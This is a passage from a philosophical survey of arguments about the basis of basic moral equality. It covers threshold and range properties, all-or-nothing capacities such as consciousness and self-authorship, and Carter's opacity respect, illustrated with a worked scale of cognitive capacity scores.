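One of two rejoinders Floris considers is that being a person depends less on luck than having a particular score does. Ben could easily have scored 110 with different teachers, but it would have taken a much greater change for him to score below 50. Floris replies that this difference in degree justifies only giving the threshold more weight than the score. If status were 0.9 for reaching the threshold plus a thousandth of one's score, Ann would have 0.98 and Ben 1.02, so his status would still be about 4 per cent higher than hers.

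Floris also imagines two infants, one with a severe cognitive disability and one without, who both grow up to be persons. The disabled child came much closer to not becoming a person. If being a person matters less when it depends more on luck, then it matters less in the disabled child's case, and the two are not equals.

The other rejoinder, which Floris finds in Christiano, is that crossing the threshold changes what a being is. On this view, it was luck that Ann scored 80 and not 70, since she would have been Ann either way, but it was not luck that she is a person, since a being that was not a person would not have been Ann. Floris answers with the example of Sara, who can weigh many moral considerations and form a detailed plan for her life. Floris thinks it far from clear that she would still be Sara if she had barely enough capacity to grasp a few principles and make simple choices.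 If she would not be, large changes above the threshold may also affect who someone is.

Sara's case is not decisive, since most people would say that a woman who lost much of her ability after a stroke was still the same woman. Floris claims only that equality should not rest on such a disputed view of the self, not that the case settles which changes preserve identity. Ordinary childhood is harder for the rejoinder to explain. Newborns cannot reflect or plan, yet they grow into persons without being replaced by another being. Someone who ties identity to the threshold must either deny this or say that babies are already above it because of what they can become.

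Floris keeps the threshold but concludes that its defenders need a separate moral reason to ignore differences above it. He looks for that reason in the attitudes that people owe to persons.

### Christiano's break between persons and animals

Christiano also has an argument that does not depend on luck. He holds that a being's status must rest on its worth, because only great worth could justify the sacrifices morality demands for others. Having a point of view is not enough to give a being this status. Someone can learn to see another person's point of view in order to manipulate them, and that point of view may include a hatred that nobody has reason to promote.

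He distinguishes living things, sentient animals and rational beings, and thinks the worth of each kind calls for its own response. People should not destroy living things gratuitously or cause sentient ones unnecessary pain. Rational beings differ from both because they can think about values as values, for example by asking whether the rules of their group are good ones. Higher mammals such as chimpanzees follow something like norms, but as far as anyone can tell they do not examine those norms and change them. Humans do revise their standards of conduct and belief, as the history of science and moral thought shows.

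This gives Christiano a large gap between persons and other animals, which is part of what a genuine threshold requires. He grants that differences among persons remain. Kirby objects that the capacity to reflect on norms also comes in degrees, so the question about rationality applies to reflection too. One could reply that a being either has some of this capacity or has none, but that reply appeals to merely having the capacity rather than to having a minimum level of it.

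Christiano thinks the break supports at least one principle that does not compare people, namely that nobody may use a rational being merely as a means. Ann's claim not to be used does not depend on how well Ben reasons. But he concedes that differences in rational capacity might affect the strength of people's claims when those claims conflict, as when someone must go overboard from a lifeboat. Kirby adds that we can imagine a hierarchy in which some people may be used more freely than others, and that most political theory in history has arguably endorsed one.

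Christiano gets from this principle to equality through a view of well-being. He holds that people do well when they enjoy appreciating and realising things that are objectively good, and that reason enables them to do so. Respect for rational beings therefore includes concern for how well their lives go. Arbitrarily letting one person do worse than another treats the worse-off person, to some extent, as a mere means. Choices and wrongdoing can justify some inequality, but otherwise only a difference in worth could. Christiano therefore has to decide whether the difference between Ann's 80 and Ben's 120 is a difference in worth, and his paper ends with a dilemma between two answers.

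If it is, people differ somewhat in status. Society should still prevent family background, strength, looks and productivity from affecting how well people's lives go, but it should let those with greater moral, aesthetic or intellectual capacities live better by exercising them. Christiano calls this "fair equality of opportunity for welfare". The principle is demanding by present standards, but under it Ben can justly have better prospects than Ann.

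If Ben's extra capacity does not give him greater worth, it is a talent. Christiano supports this view with an example of two people listening to Beethoven's first Razumovsky Quartet. They have had the same education and both love the music, but one has greater rational capacity and hears much more in it. If a drug could enhance the other's capacity, it might seem unfair to withhold it. The unfairness would be hard to explain if his lesser capacity gave him a lower status, because we respond to a being's status but have no duty to raise it. We have no duty, for example, to give a dog a drug that would make it rational.

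A sceptic can explain part of this reaction. The drug would improve the listener's life, and people have reason to benefit even beings of lower status, as when they give medicine to a dog. This explains why offering the drug would be kind, but not why withholding it would be unfair.

Christiano sees two difficulties with treating capacity as a talent. The first is that it seems to imply we should take some capacity from the better listener and give it to the other, if we could. He resists this, and suspects that the better listener's right not to be used explains only part of his resistance. The second is that he still has to explain why capacity stops affecting status above the threshold. He answers that giving a chimpanzee human reason would replace it with a new kind of being, while enhancing the listener would leave the same person. He admits that this involves a "difficult metaphysics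 of essences".

He leans towards the second answer but does not claim to have established it. Even if the first were correct, he argues, a society could not openly build its institutions on it. People disagree too deeply about what is good to agree on who is more rational, and many would see any official standard as favouritism.

### Fair terms among people who cooperate

In *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, Andersson argues that critics mistakenly judge Rawls's threshold as an account of what gives persons moral status in general. Rawls's theory is about distributive justice, which Andersson understands as the fair terms on which people who take part in a common system of social cooperation share its benefits and burdens.

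Rawls writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice." There is a clear reason to set this minimum. Social cooperation runs on public rules that participants accept, so nobody can take part without being able to understand the rules and act on them. A sense of justice makes this possible.

Andersson uses this reading to answer a charge of circularity. Rawls writes that the conception of justice settles which range property matters. D. A. Lloyd Thomas, an early critic, found this "rather extraordinary", because equality is supposed to be part of the foundation of justice. The charge would succeed if Rawls relied on the *original position*, an imagined agreement in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents or social position. Rawls designs that agreement to represent people as equals, so he cannot also use it to prove that they are equal. But Andersson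 takes him to rely on the idea of cooperation, which comes before the original position and helps justify its design.

The same reading weakens the pressure of reason, because on Andersson's account the minimum matters because it lets someone take part, whatever the capacities themselves are worth. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can play, and a grandmaster starts with the same sixteen pieces as a beginner.

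In *Artificial Persons*, a paper on whether AI systems could be persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend the minimum in a similar way, arguing that a threshold on a scale is principled if the capacity the scale measures also justifies the status. They cite Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, where people are equals because they have the moral powers "to the requisite minimum degree to be fully cooperating members of society". In their view, cooperation requires both powers, because agents without a sense of justice could not be expected to keep to fair terms, and agents without a conception of the good would have nothing to gain from cooperating. Andersson relies only on the sense of justice and leaves open whether the other power is necessary.

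Andersson concedes that none of this yet shows that participants are equals. Ann and Ben might both qualify, while Ben's higher status gave him a greater say in choosing the rules. To rule this out, Andersson proposes a weaker principle about luck, that it should not affect people's standing unless there is a good explanation of why it should. There is such an explanation for the luck of being able to cooperate at all, since without that ability the question of fair terms does not arise. But that explanation does not justify giving a more gifted participant a greater say. Andersson therefore has grounds for treating the two kinds of luck differently, which Floris objects are missing from the contingency argument.

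The remaining premise is that undeserved advantages should not normally affect standing. Andersson supports it by analogy with Rawls's argument for the difference principle. Many people think it unjust for children's prospects to depend on their parents' wealth. Rawls adds that nobody deserves their natural talents either, so talents should not determine people's shares. Andersson applies the same reasoning to standing. Those who believe that people can be entitled to the rewards of undeserved talents will resist both arguments, and Andersson accepts that intuitive arguments of this kind are rarely conclusive.

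He also allows that someone might yet explain why being a better participant matters. The obvious explanation is that better participants contribute more. Business partners who bring in more clients often get more of the profits, and Ben may produce more than Ann. But a larger share of the profits is different from a greater say over what counts as a fair division, and Rawls already permits larger shares when they benefit the worst off. If Ben threatened to leave unless he got his way, that would show that he had bargaining power, not that his terms were fair. Someone who derives morality from self-interested agreement, as Gauthier does, may not accept this distinction.

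### How much equality this secures

Andersson limits his defence to distributive justice. He says Arneson may be right that, for morality as a whole, no comparable reason for a threshold would be "remotely credible".

Because of this limit, the defence covers some decisions but not others. If Ann and Ben both need the last bed in a public hospital, a rule that favoured higher scores would be unfair to Ann, because the hospital is presumably a product of the cooperation they both take part in. But suppose they come from countries that have no dealings with each other, and a passing sailor can save only one of them from drowning. The argument about fair terms gives the sailor no reason to count them equally.

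It also affects which people the defence covers. Andersson imagines someone born with a permanent cognitive impairment who falls below the minimum and is worse off than everyone else as a result. Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, would say that justice entitles this person to compensation. Andersson accepts that there may be such a claim, but he assigns it to a different part of justice, such as a duty of assistance.

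The philosopher Christie Hartley argues that people with severe mental disabilities do cooperate, because they respond to others and contribute to family life. Andersson replies that this is a different form of cooperation with its own principles. He anticipates the objection that he is winning the argument by choosing the question, and answers that this is acceptable if the fair division of cooperative benefits is a separate question. Treating it as separate is plausible for wages and taxes but less so for the basic liberties, since few people think that a person's claim not to be enslaved depends on being able to follow the rules of an economy.

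Even so, the restricted defence may establish basic equality as Kirby defines it, since that requires only one equally shared property. A claim to fair terms from anyone one cooperates with is plausibly natural, inalienable and weighty in his sense. A sceptic could accept this and still hold that Ben's life is worth more than Ann's in every decision that is not about the terms of cooperation.

### Where the line falls

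The objection that the minimum is set arbitrarily remains. Floris points out that answering it settles who qualifies, not whether those who qualify are equals. On the worked scale, moving the minimum from 50 to 60 changes nothing for Ann or Ben. Moving it to 100 excludes Ann but does not rank those who remain.

Rawls admits that the required minimum may be hard to specify, but warns against confusing a vague threshold with the view that rights should vary with capacity. Even if surveyors could not agree whether a farm on the border was in Ohio, Columbus and Cincinnati would be equally in Ohio.

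Even a vague line needs a reason for being roughly where it is, and Kirby observes that if equality rests directly on a range, no further fact can explain the choice of range. The cooperation view explains the choice by how much capacity people need to understand and keep to shared rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that there will be hard cases at the margin, but think the reason for the status at least helps make sense of verdicts about them.

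The arbitrariness and variations objections partly overlap, because anyone who explains why a line at 50 matters must also show that no higher line does. Christiano thinks God and the angels would presumably have a higher status than humans, and he allows that there may be more than one threshold. If there could be another threshold far above Ben, a defender of equality must explain why there isn't one at 100, between Ben and Ann.

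On the cooperation view, the reason would be that Ann can take part in everything that requires fair terms. Whether she can depends partly on the rules. Very complicated laws and contracts might demand more than she could manage, while plainly written rules and help in following them might allow someone who scored 45 to take part. The minimum therefore depends partly on choices made by people who already take part, and anyone it excludes can fairly ask them why the rules are not simpler.

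## The case for a property that people have or lack, without degrees

Anyone who holds a threshold theory has to specify how much capacity is enough. Some defenders of equality try to avoid that question by basing worth on a property that has no degrees. On their view, Ann and Ben have equal worth because each is a certain kind of being, such as one with a point of view and a life to lead. Ann is a being of that kind just as fully as Ben is, even if Ben is cleverer.

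### Having a length

Kirby argues that philosophers have confused two ways of deriving an all-or-nothing property from one that comes in degrees. His example is length, which comes in degrees, though any object either is or is not more than ten metres long. Being over ten metres long is a range property, like being in Ohio, and someone has to choose the ten-metre cut-off. An object also either has a length or has none. Kirby calls having a length a *bare property*, which a thing has if it has some scalar property to any degree at all. A pin and a motorway both have a length and the number seven does not, and no one has to choose a cut-off to establish this.

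Basing worth on a property that people either have or lack makes the line between those who count and those who don't less arbitrary. If worth begins at a score of 50, a critic can ask why it doesn't begin at 49. If worth begins with having any of a capacity at all, the critic can't point to a smaller amount. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* illustrates this with the ability to choose. We can respect a being's choices only if it makes some, and a being that falls just short of being able to choose makes none.

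There may still be an underlying threshold, since a being with too little memory or understanding cannot choose at all. But this threshold is more like the freezing point of water, which people discovered rather than set. Kirby thinks that most recent defences of equality work this way, even those framed in terms of ranges. In Christiano's theory, for example, enough ordinary reasoning ability makes a being able to reflect on norms. Kirby reads two of Waldron's historical examples similarly. For Thomas Hobbes, people differ in bodily strength, but each is a mortal threat to the others. For John Locke, they differ in reasoning, but each can know God through abstract thought.

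*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives reason to doubt the comparison with water. Physics explains why water freezes at 0 °C, but nobody has a comparable account of which abilities a being needs, and how much of each, to have even minimal autonomy. Brain scans might show which beings meet a given definition of autonomy, but they can't show which definition to use.

Some sceptics object that a property without degrees cannot make people equal, because nobody could have it unequally. Lipshitz was unsure in 2018 how strong this objection was. *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* (2024) examines several arguments for the objection and concludes that they all fail. Ordinary speech supports that conclusion, since we call two candidates equally eligible for a job when both meet its conditions, even though eligibility has no degrees.

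### Sher on centres of consciousness

In *Why we are moral equals*, Sher (2014) accepts that people differ in every known empirical respect. He bases equality on the fact that each person is a centre of consciousness, with a point of view from which they live their life.

According to Lipshitz, Sher thinks that nearly all humans organise their experience around the same assumptions: that there is an external world, that they persist through time, and that they have reasons to do some things and not others. Sher also holds that these assumptions are true, that they shape consciousness into a human life, and that they explain people's most basic interests, including achieving their rational aims and having the means to do so. People's beliefs, aims and abilities differ, but Sher argues that these differences "drop out as irrelevant" if equality rests simply on being a subject whose experience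 is organised in this way.

Sher argues that people have this subjectivity equally because it is all-or-nothing. He also argues that it is not an empirical property, so no psychological test could show that one person has more of it than another. Lipshitz replies that if nobody can measure subjectivity, it is unclear how anyone could know that people have it equally. Non-empirical properties can also vary. We cannot observe goodness directly, yet some things are better than others.

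Lipshitz also questions whether subjectivity is all-or-nothing. Having a subjectivity might be like having a car, which a person either has or lacks, or like having money, which everyone can have in very different amounts. Even if a subjectivity is a single, indivisible thing, it could still vary in degree, because one person's indivisible pain can be worse than another's. People may also differ in how well they understand Sher's assumptions and how firmly they believe them.

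### Parr and Slavny on running one's own life

Parr and Slavny (2019), in *Rescuing Basic Equality*, argue that basic equality rests on the capacity for a conception of the good. They present this as a challenge to a near-consensus that no psychological capacity can be the basis of equality. Kirby quotes their definition, under which people have this capacity if they can "form, revise, and pursue beliefs about the good" through critical deliberation. A woman uses this capacity when she considers whether her career is worth the strain on her family and then changes jobs.

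People differ in how well they use this capacity to deliberate. Parr and Slavny reply that what matters is a person's interest in using it at all. Someone who deliberates badly is still deliberating, just as someone who sings badly is still singing. The interest in deliberating rests on a weighty interest in being the author of one's own life, which they think poor deliberators have as much as good ones.

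Parr and Slavny call the capacity for a conception of the good a range property, because a being must have certain other abilities to a sufficient degree to have it. Kirby thinks it is a bare property, since their definition includes no minimum level of the capacity itself.

### Ebert on phenomenal consciousness

In *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, the philosopher Rainer Ebert (2018) rejects all thresholds on mental capacities, arguing that they attach a momentous difference in status to an insignificant difference between two beings. Jeff McMahan had suggested giving beings near the line an intermediate status, but Ebert argues that this doesn't solve the problem. An intermediate band has two edges, and the same objection applies to each.

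Ebert concludes that if we want to keep moral equality, we must base it on an all-or-nothing property that is not defined by a threshold on a scale. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is presumably something it is like to be a dog, but not a brick.

On this proposal, the chimpanzee in the worked example has the same full status as Ann and Ben, despite its score of 30. The artificial mind, with its score of 10,000, has full status if and only if it is conscious. A later article, *Being a World Unto One's Self*, develops the proposal and accepts that it greatly enlarges the community of equals. Ebert (2022) concludes in *New article, defending a novel account of full and equal moral status* that killing a conscious animal is no less seriously wrong than killing a human.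 Someone who wants to rank humans above animals therefore cannot use Ebert's solution.

### Kirby's objection

Kirby grants that a bare property helps to place the line. But he argues that it does not remove the variations objection, because the bare property is the property of having some amount of a capacity, and people have that capacity in different amounts.

Suppose that the capacity for a conception of the good appears once a being's score for general capacity passes 50, and then grows by one point for every point above 50.

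| Being | Capacity score | Any capacity for a conception of the good? | Amount of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee | 30 | No | 0 |
| Ann | 80 | Yes | 30 |
| Ben | 120 | Yes | 70 |
| An artificial mind | 10,000 | Yes | 9,950 |

The third column shows why Ann counts and the chimpanzee does not, but the difference between Ann and Ben returns in the fourth. It is also larger in this example, since Ben has 1.5 times Ann's general capacity but about 2.3 times her capacity for a conception of the good. This even helps the sceptic, because such ratios need a scale with a natural zero, and having none of a capacity provides one.

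Kirby asks Parr and Slavny why someone with a more complete, consistent and reflective conception of the good does not have a greater interest in being the author of her life. Parr and Slavny leave the details of that interest to theories of self-authorship and say that, on most plausible theories, it is an interest in using the capacity at all. Kirby answers that such theories assume the intuition that the sceptic disputes.

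Kirby similarly asks Sher why, if consciousness matters so much, more consciousness does not matter more. Sher says that merely having more complex and sophisticated plans does not give one person a greater interest in succeeding than another. Kirby objects that Sher never explains why.

One can hold that any amount of a capacity gives a being some standing and that more of the capacity gives it more standing. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* attributes such a view to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that any being with any autonomy has some standing, and that "the higher the level of autonomy, the stronger the rights." Kagan's view needs no minimum level of autonomy, but it is not egalitarian. Anyone who bases equality on simply having a capacity therefore needs a further argument that the amount doesn't matter.

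### Husi on the differences between inner worlds

Husi also argues against Sher that people could all be subjects, each as fully as the next, and still not be equals as subjects. He compares Sher's claim to saying that each of us is equally a person with some money in the bank, which is little comfort to someone with two cents.

Sher thinks that each person matters because each has an inner world. Husi replies that inner worlds differ in ways that bear on their importance, whether or not some people are more conscious than others. For example, some people have deep empathy for others, while psychopaths have very little for anyone. If an inner world gives its owner moral importance, it is hard to see why its contents could not add to or subtract from that importance. People would then share Sher's assumptions but still differ in other features that matter.

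Sher's defenders can answer that the contents of a person's inner world affect how well the person's life is going, but not how much the person matters. Severe depression can leave someone with few interests and little feeling for other people. Her friends do not conclude that she now counts for less, and many would think she had a stronger claim to their help. Husi could explain this by saying that people should give priority to those who are badly off, whatever their worth. But that priority does not explain why deceiving or robbing her would be just as wrong as it was before she became ill. That judgement fits Sher's view more easily, although a sceptic about equality might not share it.

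### Interests that do not grow with ability

The best reply to Kirby is that some interests do not become stronger as a person gets better at using the relevant capacity. The interest in freedom of worship is a plausible example. A theologian may have a carefully argued faith, while a villager knows only a few prayers. If the state bans their religion, it seems to wrong them both, and few people would say that it wrongs the theologian more because his beliefs are better worked out.

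Life plans provide a harder test. Suppose Ann wants to run a bakery in her home town and raise her children. Ben plans to train as an engineer, work abroad for ten years, start a company and retire early to write history, and he has a second plan in case the company fails. The government then assigns everyone a job and a place to live. Ben loses a more elaborate plan, but both lose control over the course of their lives. If that control is what matters, as Parr and Slavny believe, Ann has as strong a complaint against the policy as Ben.

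Sher also makes the more ambitious claim that people have an equal interest in the *success* of their plans. If a flood destroyed Ann's bakery and Ben's company, Ann could easily lose more, since she had built her life around the bakery and Ben has another plan ready. The complexity of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how much its owner has at stake. But the stakes still vary, because some people care intensely about one ambition and others would be content with any of several lives. So the interest in success is not obviously equal, even if it does not vary with ability.

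Childhood is a problem for the reply because parents seem to give more weight to a child's choices as she gets better at making them. They let a six-year-old choose her clothes and a sixteen-year-old choose what to study. Parr and Slavny could say that parents overrule young children mainly to protect the lives those children will later lead, and that adults keep the right to make foolish choices. This explains much of the practice. But if better judgement gives a child's choices more authority in their own right, the sceptic can fairly ask why that authority stops increasing in adulthood.

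Floris raises a further difficulty with the example of Sara, who after an injury can make simple choices but can no longer plan her life in detail. She can still run her life to some extent, so her interest in using the capacity *at all* is still satisfied. Yet the injury has plainly harmed her. People must therefore also have an interest in using the capacity well, and Parr and Slavny have to explain why this interest does not affect status.

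They could reply that it concerns her well-being. Sara's life has become worse in an important respect, but overruling the choices she can still make would wrong her as much as overruling her earlier choices would have. Most people would probably agree, which supports the reply. But Kirby asked why only one of the two interests bears on status, and a judgement about a case does not explain that.

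Even so, an equal interest in running one's own life could be enough for basic equality as Kirby defines it, whether or not other interests vary with ability. It would protect Ann from a law that let people like Ben make her decisions for her. It might not give her an equal chance of the last hospital bed, because that decision depends on the interest in staying alive, which a sceptic may think is stronger in people who can do more with their lives.

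### Whether consciousness comes in degrees

Ebert's proposal depends on consciousness being all-or-nothing. According to Zuolo (2019) in *Misadventures of Sentience*, Ebert accepts that someone could think consciousness emerged gradually, both in evolution and in the growth of an individual animal. But Ebert thinks the all-or-nothing view is at least as plausible at first sight, because there either is or is not something it is like to be a given animal.

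Zuolo objects that consciousness depends on abilities and features of the nervous system that come in degrees, and that Ebert has therefore brought back the threshold he wanted to avoid. He makes the same objection to Alasdair Cochrane, who bases equal worth on having interests and says that a being either has them or does not. But a property can depend on something that comes in degrees without being arbitrary, as the example of freezing shows. If brains of a certain complexity produce experience and slightly simpler ones produce none, the line between them is a fact about nature, even if nobody can yet find it.

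The proposal faces a more serious problem if nature has no such line. There might be animals, or fetuses at some stages of development, for which it is neither true nor false that there is something it is like to be them. Ebert would then have to give these beings full status, no status or something in between, and he has already rejected an intermediate status for beings near a threshold.

Even a sharp line would leave differences among the beings above it. People with hyperalgesia feel more pain than others do from the same injury, and Lipshitz cites such conditions as a reason to doubt that sentience is all-or-nothing. A person who has just woken is less alert than she will be an hour later, though nobody thinks that her moral status rises in that hour. But Ebert's ground is the *capacity* for consciousness, which may differ between species in more lasting ways. Some animals may have only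 brief and simple experiences, while others remember, anticipate and feel many kinds of emotion. Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, therefore denies that a single notion of sentience can support equal standing for all sentient animals. Joshua Shepherd argues that the value within a being's conscious experience, including its emotional character and complex overall shape, partly explains the being's degree of moral status.

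If Shepherd is right, being conscious at all is a bare property, and Kirby's question applies to it too. Ebert could answer as Parr and Slavny do, by naming an interest that every conscious being has equally. The obvious candidate is an interest in continuing to have experiences, which would explain why killing any conscious being is equally wrong. But a mouse with a few months to live seems to lose much less by dying than Ann, who would lose decades with her children and the bakery she had planned. To hold that killing the mouse is as wrong as killing Ann, Ebert has to deny that the wrongness of killing depends on how much the victim loses.

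## The case for respect that does not measure capacities

Rawls, Sher, and Parr and Slavny all need to explain why the amount of a capacity stops mattering once a person has enough of it, or has it at all. Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, looks for the explanation in how people ought to treat one another. Even if Ben reasons better than Ann, on Carter's view it would be disrespectful to measure how well they reason to decide what either is entitled to.

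In a later interview, Carter says he came to the problem through the economist Amartya Sen. Sen observed that people differ in their natural ability to turn resources into things they can do, and he argued for making their basic capabilities equal. Carter thought this argument was incomplete, because Sen had described people as unequal and then recommended equality without naming any respect in which they were already equal. Aristotle also saw natural inequalities of this kind but did not recommend removing them, and Carter wondered whether Aristotle was more consistent than Sen.

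### From respect to equal entitlements

Carter accepts Rawls's idea that being a person is a range property, but he thinks we need a reason to attend to that property and not to people's scores. The reason cannot be that people are equals, or the argument would be circular. Carter finds it in *opacity respect*, which means keeping an external view of people and refusing to "look inside" them. Using some details from Kirby's reconstruction, we can set out the argument in five steps:

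1. Anyone with at least a minimum of the capacities for agency has a dignity that others must respect.
2. Respecting this dignity includes protecting people's *outward dignity*, which they have when they can present themselves to others as agents without having their inner workings exposed.
3. To protect it, others must take people's conduct at face value and abstain from judging the capacities behind it.
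4. So once someone meets the minimum, her exact level of capacity is not a permissible reason for giving her more or less than anyone else.
5. The fact that she meets the minimum is still a permissible reason, and it is equally true of everyone who does. It therefore supports the same basic entitlements for all of them.

The argument reaches equality only in its last step. In the example scale, an official who follows Carter's rule may use the fact that Ann and Ben both score at least 50, but not the fact that one scores 80 and the other 120. Any rule that uses only the permitted fact must give them the same result. The official can still treat them differently for other reasons, such as illness or a crime one of them has committed.

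People cannot help noticing that some of their acquaintances think more clearly than others, and Carter asks only that they keep this out of their reasons for action. The philosopher Christopher Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, compares this to Joseph Raz's exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, if a father with authority over his daughter tells her to do the dishes, she is supposed to stop weighing other ways to spend the next ten minutes. Bennett also compares opacity respect to tact. A tactful guest may know that the hosts have been quarrelling but behaves as if she did not.

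The third step needs the most support, and for it Carter draws on P. F. Strawson's account of the *reactive attitudes*, such as praise, blame and resentment, which people direct at those they hold responsible. Suppose Ann breaks a promise to Ben and he resents it. If he then traces the broken promise to her poor memory and weak self-control, he may stop resenting her and start seeing her as a problem to be managed. Carter's worry, as Kirby interprets it, is that looking inside people in this way would "dismantle" their agency by explaining it away. Kirby thinks this also suggests that the minimum lies wherever a being first has the kind of agency that makes praise and blame appropriate.

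### Votes weighted by competence

A state could test every adult's political judgement and give one vote for every 40 points, so that Ann gets two votes and Ben gets three. Carter's objection would apply even if the test were perfectly reliable and officials never rigged it. By making Ann's share of power depend on how well she thinks, the state would treat her ability to think as something for officials to inspect and put a value on.

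The same objection could explain why some citizens of Lipshitz's imaginary Knowersville want to leave, even though the chip there makes no mistakes. They can complain that the city has no right to use people's scores to decide who gets a vote or a hospital bed.

A state needs some way to tell who meets the minimum. Most states use age to decide who can vote, and age reveals very little about how one adult's judgement compares with another's. A pass-or-fail test would reveal more, but it would not rank the people who passed.

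States also regularly grade people's abilities, as when they license surgeons. Carter allows that opacity respect may not be appropriate in every context, but he thinks it is appropriate where we believe people should be treated as equals. His main example is the relation between a state and its citizens. An examiner who fails a trainee surgeon judges her skill at surgery without lowering her standing as a citizen. The distinction is not always so clear, since surgery also requires reasoning and judgement.

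Carter has changed the details of who owes this respect to whom. In *Basic Equality and the Site of Egalitarian Justice*, Carter (2013) proposes two kinds of basic equality, one for relations between individuals and another for relations between the state and each citizen. The political theorist Christopher Nathan later objected that if individuals pursue equality on the state's behalf, the theory would absurdly forbid many everyday assessments people make of one another. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) answers by separating two versions of the theory. On the "state only" version, individuals have no duty of opacity. On the "twofold" version, individuals must not act on judgements of one another's basic capacities for agency, and the state must also ignore certain less basic ones. Under the twofold version, an employer could turn down an applicant for being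 bad at accounting, but could not treat him as a lesser person for being slow to reason.

The choice between these versions affects how much equality the theory provides. If only the state owes opacity respect, the sailor who can rescue either Ann or Ben may save Ben because Ben's score is higher. If individuals owe it too, the sailor must ignore the scores. The twofold version therefore applies to a case that Andersson's argument about cooperation does not cover.

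Opacity respect also rules out some attitudes that look harmless. Carter gives the example of a "tolerant racist", who does not interfere with people he considers inferior. If he takes his low opinion of their basic capacities into account when deciding to tolerate them, he still fails to respect them as equals.

### Whether refusing to look makes people equal

Husi, Arneson and Sher all think Carter avoids the problem of basic equality rather than solving it. A teacher who refuses to read exam papers does not make them equally good, and nobody finds out how good they are. Husi adds that a duty not to judge people's capacities would prevent us from finding out whether people are equal in status, so we should remain agnostic.

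In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) replies to several critics by clarifying three points about his theory. The first is that range properties are common in social life and depend on lower-level facts. Someone can have good reason to consider only the higher level without denying that the lower one exists. For example, a court enforces two valid contracts in the same way even if one is much better drafted.

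Carter also says that societies construct a person's moral or political status, and that they ought to base it on whether the person meets the minimum, not on the underlying scores. Finally, he argues that equal status needs some empirical basis, and that only a property like meeting the minimum could provide it. This last claim challenges critics who reject his basis for equality but still believe that people are equals.

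The claim about construction is the best answer to the comparison with exams. An exam paper is good or bad before anyone reads it. Ann, however, is a citizen because the law gives that status to everyone who meets certain conditions, and examining her more closely would not show how much of a citizen she is. If moral status works in the same way, Carter is not ignoring a ranking that already exists.

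A sceptic will deny that it works in the same way. Societies have constructed the statuses of noble and serf as well as citizen, and most people think serfs had a claim to better treatment whatever their society decided. Carter agrees that such societies went wrong, since he says how status *ought* to be constructed. His reason is that persons have a claim to opacity respect. That claim cannot be a social construction, and he needs it to be equally strong for everyone.

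Husi also doubts whether respect requires opacity. Williams wrote that each person is owed "an effort of identification", an attempt to see the world from that person's point of view, and this seems to require looking inside the person. But trying to understand someone's point of view is different from grading her ability to form one. A friend can listen to Ann's reasons for leaving her job, and take them seriously, without rating how well she reasons. The friend may learn something about her abilities by listening, but Carter objects only to using such knowledge to decide how to treat her.

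### A duty that could be stronger for some people

Kirby grants that a person either shows someone opacity respect or does not. But the duty to show it could matter more in some cases than in others. If the point of the duty is to stop people's agency from being dismantled, it should be stronger towards those with more agency to lose. Suppose an emergency could be averted only by exposing and acting on one person's capacities. Kirby's argument implies that it would be better to do this to Ann, who has less agency, than to Ben.

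Carter could reply that nobody may make this choice. To pick Ann because she has less agency, the decision-maker would have to act on the kind of comparison that opacity respect forbids. This holds even if the scores are already known, because the duty forbids using such knowledge as well as seeking it. A community that followed the duty would therefore never favour Ben because of his score.

This reply is good enough for many practical purposes, but it shows only that people may not act on any difference in the duty's strength, not that the duty is equally strong in both cases. Husi's complaint therefore applies again. One could answer that a ranking nobody may ever use hardly counts as a ranking. That may satisfy someone who thinks of status as a guide to how people should be treated, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks of status as a kind of value that people have.

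### What courts do when they look inside

Kirby also doubts that looking inside people destroys their agency. He gives the example of provocation, a common-law defence that reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer suddenly and temporarily lost self-control. To decide whether the defence applies, the court has to consider how much control the defendant had. If the defence succeeds, the court still holds him responsible and convicts him of manslaughter, because it thinks his agency was reduced but not absent.

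Bennett came to Carter's theory through a different question about criminal justice, whether a state may compel serious repeat offenders to take drugs that make them less dangerous. He argues that the state may have the knowledge it needs to change their behaviour, and may even be permitted to gather it, but that equal respect forbids acting on it. He allows that other considerations might outweigh this one in a desperate enough situation, and that the state might then have to use the drugs, but he thinks something of moral value would still be lost.

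Bennett has to explain why courts may consider duress, loss of control and automatism, or study an offender's psychology before sentencing and parole. According to Kirby, he answers that these inquiries establish what the person did, given her intentions and reasons, and so what she has to answer for. A woman who hits someone during a seizure has not, in the full sense, hit anyone. On this account, the court takes a person's agency at face value and does not second-guess or pre-empt it.

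Kirby agrees that these practices respect the defendant's agency, but thinks they do so *because* the court examines her capacities. If the court refused to consider how much control she had, it would blame her for things she could not help. So he suggests that respecting someone's agency in these cases requires breaking the rule of opacity.

Bennett's defence works better for some of these practices than for others. A jury that asks whether Ann lost control on a particular night need not ask how much self-control she has in general, or whether she has less than Ben. Duress often depends more on her situation than on her abilities. A parole board, however, tries to predict what a prisoner will do, so it may have to judge lasting features of his character and self-control. Kirby's first point holds even there, since the board can judge that a prisoner has poor self-control and still regard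 him as responsible for what he did.

Kirby mentions a deeper problem that Carter inherits from Strawson. Even if it would be terrible for people to stop praising and blaming one another, praise and blame might not be justified. If a closer look showed that Ann could not have kept her promise, the value of holding people responsible would not make it fair to resent her.

### Help that depends on a diagnosis

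Opacity respect also conflicts with some theories about what a just society should make equal. Luck egalitarians often want to compensate people for a lack of natural ability. If the ability is one of those that make someone a person, the state would have to measure it to decide how much to pay. Carter concludes that such policies undermine the only good reason he knows for treating people as equals. Theories about the distribution of freedom, or of Rawls's "primary social goods", do not have this problem, because these things are outside the person. This surprised Carter, who had thought of himself as closer to the luck egalitarians than to Rawls.

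The political philosopher Gabriel Wollner objects that people have a duty to help others and often cannot carry it out without finding out what they lack. In a passage that Floris quotes, Wollner says that if opacity respect rules out compensation in such a case, "so much the worse for opacity respect". He proposes to base equality on being human instead.

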